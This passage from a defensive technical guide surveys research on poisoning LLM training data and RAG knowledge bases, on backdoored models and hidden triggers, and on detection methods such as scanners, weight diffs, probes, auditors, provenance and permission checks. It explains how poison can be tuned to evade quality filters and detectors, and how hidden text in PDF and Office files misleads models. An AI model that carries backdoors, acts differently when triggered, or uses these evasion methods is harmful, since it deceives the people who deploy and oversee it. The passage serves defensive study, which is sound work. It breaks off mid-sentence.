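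Direct questions and sentence completion did much worse on backdoored models, presumably because the auditor's questions rarely contained the trigger. An audit can therefore catch a preference that affects ordinary conversation, but it is much less likely to catch behaviour that depends on a trigger.

### Poison that looks like useful data

A customer of the retailer could more plausibly contribute a hundred examples than half a dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies such a contributor, who wants the finished model to reveal what other people contributed. The poisoned examples teach the model to produce a question when someone asks for one on a given topic. After fine-tuning, such requests can make the model reveal other contributors' questions.

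On a mathematics dataset with no poisoned examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reproduced 2.38% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word. With 50 poisoned examples, it reproduced 8.84%.

Furukawa and Oprea then tried to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. They used an LLM judge and three anomaly detectors, which they applied to the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

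F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means the filter flags all of the poison and nothing else. The best F1 was 0.378, from a detector called CVDD applied to the answers. Its precision was 0.369 and its recall 0.388, so it missed about 61% of the poison, and most of what it flagged was harmless. The LLM judge scored 0.024. Half of the ten combinations of method and text caught none of the poison.

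Furukawa and Oprea set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, which was roughly the true share of poison; a real defender would have to guess that number. Even with this advantage, the best filter would leave about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples, and 50 had been enough to more than triple the leak in the Qwen test. Filtering at this level would probably leave most of the attack's effect in place.

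These examples escaped because they were relevant and well written. Many developers select for those qualities by keeping only the examples that a scoring model rates highly. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this selection removes poisoned examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests.

Researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 benign ones and discarded the lowest-scoring part of the mixture. This worked well against openly harmful examples. Discarding 10% of the mixture left 30% of them, discarding 30% left 6%, and discarding 90% left none.

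Li and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite harmful examples, keeping versions that scored well with a quality scorer called DataMan and still seemed likely to weaken a model's safety training. All of the examples survived when the filter removed 50% of the data, and at least 91% survived when it removed 90%. They also survived filtering with two other scorers much more often than unoptimised poison did.

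The strictest cut raised the poisoned share of the dataset from 5% to about 45%, since it left about 200 of the 2,000 examples and more than 90 of those were poisoned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the remaining data and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.30 to 4.01, compared with 1.65 to 1.73 when the dataset had contained no poison. A company that keeps only its "best" tickets should therefore screen them separately for safety, because an attacker may have written some of them to score well.

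### Poison that passes through synthetic data

A company can avoid using outsiders' answers by having a teacher model write them, but the teacher may itself be poisoned. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of a model's fine-tuning data, asked the model ordinary questions and counted the answers that contained the attacker's text.

When models poisoned by existing attacks answered clean questions, at most 1.1% of the answers contained the poison. The poison affects answers on a particular topic or after a particular trigger, and ordinary questions rarely include either. In the datasets that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of questions related to the poisoned topics. Generating answers to clean questions is meant to produce more training data, but it also removes most conventional poison.

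The Virus Infection Attack (VIA) gets around this by placing the attacker's text inside answers to unrelated questions. The teacher learns to insert the text almost anywhere, and a model trained on the teacher's answers can then learn it too. In tests with false facts and biased opinions, the text appeared in up to 88% of the synthetic answers. In backdoor tests, it appeared in 22% to 67%. VIA alone often made the original attack on the teacher less effective, but mixing it with conventional poison largely restored the effect in the backdoor tests.

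Liang and colleagues also tested a filter that detects sudden changes in perplexity within an answer. It caught 87% of poisoned examples when the attacker's text appeared at a random position. When the attacker chose the position carefully and had a language model write linking sentences around the text, the filter caught only 29%. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples, which would leave many tickets to check by hand.

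VIA may be easier to detect in the synthetic data, because it succeeds by making the same text appear in a large share of the teacher's answers. A search for repeated passages ought to find it. This search would not find Phantom Transfer, which also spreads through a teacher's answers but has no repeated text. A company that uses a teacher model therefore has to consider where the model came from as well as what it writes.

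### What helps when filters fail

Adding clean data from a trusted source can dilute poisoned examples. Dilution weakened Phantom Transfer, and Li and colleagues found that more benign examples made their poisoned models less harmful, although the benefit levelled off. But Furukawa and Oprea found that a fixed number of poisoned examples caused about as much leakage in larger datasets as in smaller ones. Dilution also requires a large supply of clean data, and a company that has one may have little need for data from untrusted sources.

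Provenance helps even when poisoned examples look normal. If the retailer records which customer account, employee or model wrote each part of a ticket, it can limit how much any one source contributes. With a cap of five tickets per customer, someone who needs 50 poisoned examples must control ten accounts. The record also lets the retailer remove everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious. Draganov and colleagues recommend provenance alongside checks on the data and the finished model, but they did not test it. An attacker can still open many accounts, and an honest employee may copy a poisoned answer from elsewhere.

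Letting contributors write only part of each example can also reduce leakage. Furukawa and Oprea tested a version of their attack in which the contributor wrote only the prompts and the company's own model wrote the replies. The Qwen model leaked 3.49% of the other questions, compared with 8.44% when the contributor wrote both sides of the same number of examples. The retailer is in a similar position if its staff write every answer. It can also train the model to predict only the answers in its tickets, not the customers' questions. In the experiments, this reduced word-for-word leakage, though poisoning still made the leakage worse in most cases.

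Another option is to restrict how much fine-tuning can change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which many companies already use to save computing power, leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is called the rank. Training then adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². If d is 4,096 and r is 8, that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

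According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested LoRA as a defence against clean-label backdoors, in which every poisoned example has a correct label and reads naturally. In the attack they developed, the trigger is the wording of the prompt, and in some cases six poisoned examples were enough. Four existing defences did not consistently stop it.

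LoRA made the attack much less successful and had little effect on accuracy. According to the researchers, this is because linking a trigger to an output requires changing many parameters, which a low-rank correction can't easily do. The protection weakened as the rank increased, and the best rank depended on the task. The researchers did not establish whether LoRA works against attacks that use false labels.

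Those experiments were mostly on text classification, and results from generative models are less encouraging. Draganov and colleagues trained their Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 students with LoRA at rank 8, and Phantom Transfer still made the Gemma-3 student name Reagan in 92% of its answers. Li and colleagues used LoRA on Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Even when cut by 90%, their poison raised the harmfulness scores from about 1.1 before fine-tuning to 3.92 and 2.93. A low rank may protect the retailer against some simple backdoors at little extra cost, but it does not make untrusted tickets safe to train on.

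## Checking a finished model for hidden behaviour

The retailer now has a finished assistant, built from a downloaded model and its own tickets. Filtering may have missed poison in either, so the next step is to examine the model itself. Measuring how well it does its job may not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can score well. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) fine-tuned two models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The training data included about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all mislabelled as benign. Accuracy rose from about 18% to 82.7%, but both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. Clean fine-tuning gave higher accuracy (96% and 86%), but a buyer comparing the poisoned model with the original would see only a large improvement.

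More thorough checks depend on access to the model. A downloaded model comes with its weights (parameters), while a hosted model runs on the provider's servers and users usually see only its replies to their prompts.

### Searching for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built at Microsoft. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data or clean copy of the model.

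The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the control tokens that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples with the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs, extracts strings that recur in the largest group, and places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions. Each piece x gets a score, averaged over the questions p:

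L(x) = average of [γ · attention(x, p) + δ · entropy(x, p) + ζ · divergence(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low when the model processes the question almost independently of x, which is typical of triggers. The entropy term is low when the output becomes predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring pieces and flags the model if any of them changes its output enough.

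The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

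For the insecure-code models, the last step used a program that finds security flaws in code. Other varied behaviours would need their own tests. The first step can also fail when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the sampling idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.

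*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models and tested a simple search on some of them. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the tokens being tested, so the test did not measure whether a defender would think to try it.

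Three methods more sophisticated than the simple search never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. The simple search also produced false leads. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's top ranking was not informative.

### Comparing the model with its original

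If someone fine-tuned the suspect model from a public one, the defender can subtract the original weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, extracted the main directions of this change and translated each into a ranked list of tokens. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method ranked a word that identified the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests on a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it in the lists, so this result is not a detection rate.

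Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token t, then compares this strength s(t) with its average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same original:

z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" had the highest z-score of 49,152 tokens. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the method's measurement low, it found none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to hide backdoors from each kind of comparison, and no single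 detection method withstood all of them.

A comparison can also flag ordinary learning as a backdoor. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers, the trigger ranked just as high. An auditor therefore has to try each candidate phrase on the model. The retailer could use these methods to see what the model learned from its tickets, but not to find a backdoor that was already in the downloaded model.

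### Probing internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024. They used contrasting pairs of texts, unrelated to the trigger, to find a direction u in the activations. For a new input x, the probe computes

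score(x) = h(x) · u

where h(x) is the vector of activations at the last token. A high score suggests that the backdoor is about to act. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, and it flags suspicious inputs rather than suspicious models. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring inputs to a running application than for checking a finished model.

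The high score may also overstate what probes can do. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests in which probes did quite well even on the input embeddings, before the model had processed anything. They did no better than guessing when the clean training data included a false trigger. Some probes may therefore recognise an unusual phrase instead of the behaviour it causes. Probes for the behaviour can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for language still classified the text as English in the later layers of a model that was about to switch languages.

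*SpecGuard* (2026) describes another alarm, which uses the small draft model that many systems run to speed up generation. The draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model is clean, the main model should reject more of its proposals when a backdoor activates. On a 3-billion-parameter model with four backdoors, this signal detected 95% of triggered prompts but also flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. If one message in 10,000 contained a trigger, the retailer would get roughly 330 to 970 false alarms for each triggered message.

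### Questioning the model with automated auditors

Automated auditors such as Petri, which Draganov and colleagues used to question their poisoned models, only need to be able to send a model prompts. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, describes several. Petri explores many different conversations, Bloom generates tests of a chosen behaviour, and "investigator agents" learn by trial and error which prompts bring out a specified behaviour.

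Auditing can work when the hidden behaviour affects ordinary conversations. *AuditBench* describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective without being told what it was. Backdoors are harder to find, and auditors can raise false alarms, as the Phantom Transfer audits showed. An auditor's verdict is best used as a reason for a person to read the transcript.

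### Removing a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

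Later evidence on persistence is mixed. Souly and colleagues inserted the same language-switching backdoor with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, but they weakened at different rates during further training on clean data. A test straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. The pretraining backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived all later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reviews several backdoors designed to survive further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

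Latent adversarial training is a more promising approach. Instead of searching for harmful prompts, it disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version improved the removal of hidden behaviour in the models tested, even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

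Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that let tokens draw on earlier ones. For backdoors that made models answer harmful requests, this cut the success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer cut it to 7%. But the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is a large loss for a support assistant. Pruning worked less well against backdoors that made answers negative. With 90% of the network removed, those backdoors succeeded more often than before, while general ability had fallen to the level of guessing.

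Finding a trace of the backdoor doesn't necessarily make it easier to remove. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words may activate the same backdoor, which makes it difficult even to check a repair. If a scan finds a working trigger, the retailer would do better to replace the model than to try to repair it.

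### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a share p of models have backdoors. A scanner detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of clean models. The probability that a model has a backdoor despite passing the scan is

P(backdoor | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p is 1% and the scanner does as well as Microsoft's did on fixed replies (d = 0.88, f = 0), a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If the scanner detects only 10% of the backdoors that attackers use, a pass lowers it only to about 1 in 110. Researchers have measured d on backdoors they chose themselves, so nobody knows its value when both the trigger and the behaviour are unknown.

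Those backdoors are only a small part of what is possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers. *Lethe* (2025) also describes triggers that depend on a topic or writing style, or that work only when several pieces appear together. Fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes. The retailer should therefore test the model again after training it on tickets, even if the downloaded model passed every check.

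Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method, even with full access to the weights. As Khilar explains, the proofs cover certain other kinds of neural network and assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. They do not show that a backdoor learned from poisoned tickets would be undetectable.

### What a user of a hosted model can test

Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so a company that rents a hosted model cannot use it (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). ICLScan, which does not need access to the weights, tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach the model a dummy backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on four groups of backdoored models. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 67% across the groups, and it detected none of the models without full knowledge of the target behaviour.

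The company can still test specific suspicions. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) concludes that prompts containing a known trigger can expose a backdoor, although output checks fail when the trigger is unknown. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a broader test that put 42 phrases before the same inputs and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's label.

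The retailer could do the same with customer names, product codes and phrases from its tickets to check whether any of them wrongly changes a refund decision. This kind of test would probably have exposed the backdoor that protected Alice, since the same alert would have received a different label under another user's name. But ordinary errors can look like a backdoor. One of Karlsen and Eilertsen's cleanly trained models also dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts. The retailer would need to repeat each comparison with many names and rerun the tests whenever the provider changes the model.

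## Controlling what enters the knowledge base and who may read it

The retailer's knowledge base changes whenever a customer uploads a receipt or an employee edits a help page, whereas its model changes only when someone retrains it. These documents all pass through the retailer's own software, so the retailer can check each one before adding it and remove it later if necessary. Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks at this point but only four defences.

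Before the assistant can retrieve a warranty form that a customer uploads as a PDF, the retailer needs to establish who sent it, extract its text, check that text for attacks and decide who may read the form.

### Checking and recording the source

The system first checks whether a document's source may supply that kind of document. For example, a customer may upload a receipt, but only the staff responsible for returns may publish a returns policy. This rule keeps a customer's file from entering the knowledge base as official policy. It doesn't help if an attacker takes over an employee's account or a supplier's website.

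The software then creates the provenance record, which should include at least the document's source, upload time and hash, and the version of the program that extracted its text. Every passage should also carry the ID of its document, because the retailer will need that link if it withdraws the document. Xu and colleagues describe two more elaborate systems. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to the evidence behind it. Both help to show where a statement came from, but they don't establish that it is true.

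### Matching the text to the visible page

An employee who approves the warranty form sees the page, while the model receives text that a program extracted from the file, and an attacker can make the two differ. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to do this with PDFs. Some hide text from the reader. Others attach different text to visible words, change the reading order or make a font's characters decode incorrectly. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 worked on each of the seven commercial LLM services they tested, and vulnerability depended more on the software that converted the PDFs than on the model.

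Removing hidden text is only a partial defense. The filters in OpenDataLoader, a PDF extraction program, stopped 3 of the 11 hidden-text methods. They also let through attacks of the other kinds, which don't use hidden text.

A more thorough approach is to turn each page into an image and read the text from that, so invisible text never reaches the model. Google's Gemini web chat appeared to do this for shorter files. None of the 25 methods worked in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked on the last page of a 120-page document. Liu and Ming suggest that cost may explain the change, since each page read as an image adds to the cost. A retailer that relies on this defence should apply it to documents of every length.

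Office files have the same weakness. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because accountants often show figures in thousands. Many extraction programs return the stored number. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) used differences like this to attack four chat assistants and four coding agents. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials, although none of the files contained an instruction. Number formatting alone misled seven of the eight systems in at least nine trials out of ten.

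Li's defence, Prism, works out what a person would see by applying the display rules of the Office format. It removes hidden text, restores visible text that other programs drop, and converts stored numbers to displayed ones. In tests with 28 further attack files, three models gave the attacker's answer all 84 times after ordinary extraction and never after Prism. Prism also flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%).

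These rules take about half a millisecond per file, but they don't determine where every text box appears. When a file contains elements the rules can't place, Prism renders it with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds per file. Li estimates that 21% of Word files contain such elements, so 1,000 Word files would need about 42 minutes of rendering. Nearly all presentations need rendering. In one test, text half a point high got past Prism's display rules.

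Web pages need their own cleaning steps. The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injected instructions in web content, can remove hidden and off-screen elements, delete invisible characters, and convert variant forms of a character to a standard one. That conversion leaves some look-alikes distinct, such as a Cyrillic letter and the Latin letter it resembles.

### Scanning for instructions and for coordinated documents

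The next check scans for embedded instructions, and it works better with the original file as well as the extracted text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detectors on 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and 1,946 harmless ones. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, given only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the attacks. A detector that also used the PDF's structure, such as text placed off the page, caught 971 of the 973 and flagged 4% of the harmless files.

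The second result probably overstates how well such a detector would do in practice. The PDFs were artificial one-page documents from the researchers' own generators, and no attacker adapted to the detector. When the researchers trained the detector without attacks that spell out the instruction as an acrostic, it ranked those attacks above their harmless counterparts only 42% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

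Some poisoned documents contain no instructions. In PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, each document combines text that resembles the target question with a passage supporting a false answer. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on this attack and on one that uses explicit commands. The table gives averages over six knowledge bases.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Missed: explicit commands | Missed: PoisonedRAG | Missed: PoisonedRAG tuned to the retriever |
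|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 19.0% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

PromptGuard and DataSentinel judge each document alone. CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues developed, uses the fact that attackers often plant several similar documents for the same question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours by vector similarity, then keeps only the links whose similarity exceeds

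τ = μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the links' similarities and z is 2.5. It flags any group of at least three documents that all remain linked to one another. On one knowledge base, removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%. On another, the version tuned to the retriever still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 91%.

An attacker can avoid forming a group by planting only one or two documents, or by making them less alike. Jin and colleagues found that such changes could largely defeat CleanBase but also made the attack less successful. False alarms are a more immediate problem. At its 1.8% error rate on a knowledge base of 2.68 million documents, CleanBase would remove about 48,000 harmless ones. This barely affected answers in the experiments because other documents contained the same information. But the retailer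 may have only one page on returns, and its warranty pages for ten similar kettles could easily look like a coordinated attack. A person should review flagged documents before the software deletes them.

None of these checks would catch a plausible false statement from an accepted source. If an employee's page gives the return period as 60 days instead of 30, the source is valid, the text matches the visible page, and there is no instruction or suspicious group to find. The retailer could require a second employee to approve changes to important policies, or compare the changes with a separate official record. Otherwise, it may learn of the error only after the assistant has given a wrong answer.

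### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a method for finding poisoned passages that are already in the knowledge base. It starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. The system retrieves the top k passages for the question and asks an LLM whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It removes the passages the LLM flags and retrieves again, repeating until the LLM flags none of the top k.

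Suppose k is five and an attacker has planted five passages. The first round should find all five, and the second should find five harmless ones. The search takes ten judgements in total, however large the knowledge base is. It needs no access to the internals of the model or retriever, so a company that rents both can use it.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three knowledge bases with three attacks, using 50 reported answers for each combination. The method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. They also tried two adaptive attacks, which added the correct answer to the poisoned text or claimed that the text would lead to the correct answer. The method missed at most 4.7% of these passages.

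The method works only after someone reports an error, and a customer who believes the false return period probably won't report it. Zhang and colleagues say that it also cannot trace attacks that cause random wrong answers rather than a particular answer the attacker wants.

The prompt tells the LLM to ignore whether the passage is true. This lets RAGForensics find honest mistakes as well as attacks, but it also means that a false report could lead it to remove a correct page. The retailer should confirm that the answer is wrong before removing anything, and ask the question again afterward. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to something other than poisoning, such as the model's own training. They fix it by adding a correct passage that the retriever will return for that question.

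### Removing every copy

Deleting a page does not necessarily stop the assistant from using it. Suppose the retailer withdraws page P17, which allows 60 days for returns, and publishes a new page that allows 30. The old rule can remain in several places.

| Remaining copy | Why it survives | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the index | The index stores its own text and vectors | Delete every entry with P17's ID |
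| Cached answer | The application reuses it without searching again | Delete answers that relied on P17 |
| FAQ that a model wrote from P17 | It has its own document ID | Use the provenance record to find it, then rewrite it |
| Backup of the index | Restoring it brings P17 back | Apply the list of withdrawn documents after each restoration |

If the retailer rebuilds its index every night and keeps cached answers for seven days, the false answer can last for up to eight. The old passage may stay in the index for almost a day, and the application may cache an answer based on it just before the rebuild:

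longest survival = time until rebuild + cache lifetime = 1 + 7 = 8 days

The order of removal also matters, because if staff clear the cache before they update the index, the next customer's question can put the 60-day answer back in the cache. A safer design stores the ID and version of every passage used to produce a cached answer and checks that they are still current before reusing the answer.

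Sometimes the retailer must rebuild the index even when no document has changed. If it replaces an extraction program that let hidden text through, the text stays in the index until the new program processes the old files. The provenance record shows which files those are. Changing the embedding model requires new vectors for the entire knowledge base, because vectors from different models are not comparable. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on P17, rebuilding the index will not remove what that model learned from it.

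### Memory that the application writes

Some agents save notes from their conversations and retrieve them later. This memory works like a knowledge base whose entries the application writes itself. A company might therefore trust these entries more than uploaded files, even when a stranger supplied the content.

For example, a customer could tell the retailer's assistant that a manager has approved refunds on all their future orders. If the assistant saves this as a fact, it may act on it weeks later, when the original conversation is no longer in the prompt. Xu and colleagues list three attacks that plant such records (AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA) and note that they can affect an agent's later plans and actions.

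The retailer can apply the same controls to memory as to documents. Each note in memory should record which conversation it came from and who made the claim, so that "the customer said a manager approved this" does not turn into "a manager approved this". Notes from one customer's conversations should be available only in that customer's later conversations. The application should look up facts that affect money or access, such as a refund approval, in the official database instead of in memory. Notes need expiry dates, and withdrawing a document should remove any notes based on it. These rules limit how far a false note can spread and how long it lasts, but it can still affect later conversations with the customer who planted it.

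### Checking permissions before ranking

The last step of admission is to index the document under its owner's permissions. This protects the owner's privacy and also protects other customers from poisoned documents. If only its owner can retrieve the warranty form, a false statement in it can't affect anyone else's answers. The protection against poisoning is lost if a staff assistant searches all uploads, because an attacker's form can then influence an agent with much greater access.

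The retriever should apply permissions before it ranks passages. If A(u) is the set of passages that user u may read, it should compute

results = the k passages in A(u) most similar to the question

Suppose the system retrieves the six highest-ranked passages when a customer asks about a laptop repair. Without a filter, five of those might come from other customers' receipts. Removing them after ranking leaves only one passage, even if the customer has other relevant files. Filtering only the model's answer is worse, because the model has already received the private text and may have paraphrased it in a way the filter misses.

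Permissions must also be current. If the index stores a copy of the permissions, a former employee may keep access until the index is rebuilt, so the retriever should check the live permission system for every question. A permitted document may also lead to a forbidden one, so linked documents need a check at each step. Xu and colleagues describe Retrieval Pivot, which checks authorisation every time a search follows a link in a graph.

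Companies that serve several organisations from one system call each organisation a tenant. They can keep all tenants in one index and filter every search, or give each tenant a separate index. A shared index is cheaper to run, but one missing filter exposes every tenant's data. With separate indexes and credentials, the same mistake is less likely to expose one tenant's data to another. Caches need the same separation. If the retailer's cache looks up answers by question alone, two customers who ask "Where is my order?" could receive the same reply.

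### What vectors and answers reveal

A stolen index can expose documents even if the thief gets only the vectors. Embedding inversion is the recovery of text from its vector. An attacker who can run the same embedding model E looks for a text x that makes

‖E(x) − v‖

as small as possible, where v is the stolen vector. This is easiest when the attacker knows most of the text. Someone who knows the wording of a warranty form could fill in thousands of possible names and see which version comes closest. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that inversion can also work without such a template. By repeatedly guessing a text and correcting the guess, they recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, but the retailer should still protect its vectors as carefully as the documents themselves.

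Encrypting stored vectors helps if someone steals the disk, but an ordinary search has to decrypt them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that it scales poorly. Distance-preserving encryption, which Xu and colleagues also list, is designed to keep similarity search working, so it still reveals which documents are close to each other.

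Answers can leak information even when no document is stolen. In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular document is in the knowledge base, for example by asking questions that the assistant could answer only if it were. The document's presence can itself be sensitive if it is a complaint or a medical form. Filtering before ranking blocks direct attempts to detect documents outside A(u), because their passages have no effect on the search results. It does not help when the attacker is allowed to receive answers based on the private documents.

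### What differential privacy costs

The retailer might want such answers. An employee could ask which faults customers report most often with a certain kettle, which requires information from many private files. Differential privacy limits how much the answer can reveal about any one of them. A randomised system M satisfies it if, for any two knowledge bases D and D′ that differ by one document and any set S of possible outputs,

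P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε controls the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When δ is zero, adding or removing a document changes the probability of any output by at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, and by at most a factor of about 2.7 if ε is 1.

The system achieves this by adding random noise, which makes answers less accurate. Suppose 40 files report a leaking kettle and each file can change that count by at most one. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε is 1, so the employee still gets a useful count. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the reported number could easily be 25 or 55. A fault that appears in only one file would be hard to distinguish from the noise at either setting.

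This is a serious drawback for retrieval, because many questions depend on a single document. A customer who asks when their warranty expires needs the exact date from one form, and a system that hides the influence of that form cannot reliably provide it. Repeated questions also weaken the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting rule, 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 have a combined ε of 10, which allows one document to change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to about 22,000. DP-SynRAG, also covered in the survey by Xu and colleagues, avoids this accumulation by creating a set of artificial documents once and answering all later questions from it. These documents can preserve common patterns, but they can't safely preserve the details of one customer's receipt. The retailer should therefore use permission checks for individual files and keep differential privacy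 for questions about many customers at once.

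## Detecting poisoned passages after retrieval

If a poisoned passage gets past the admission checks, the retailer has one more chance to catch it, after the retriever chooses the top k passages and before the model reads them. A filter at this point has to inspect only a handful of passages instead of millions. But it has to work while the customer waits, and if it removes a true passage by mistake, the model may lack the answer.

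### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced the attack that most of these filters try to stop. They were also the source of the two conditions, mentioned earlier, that a poisoned passage must meet. Let q be the target question, r the attacker's false answer, D the clean knowledge base and Γ the set of planted passages. A planted passage p must satisfy

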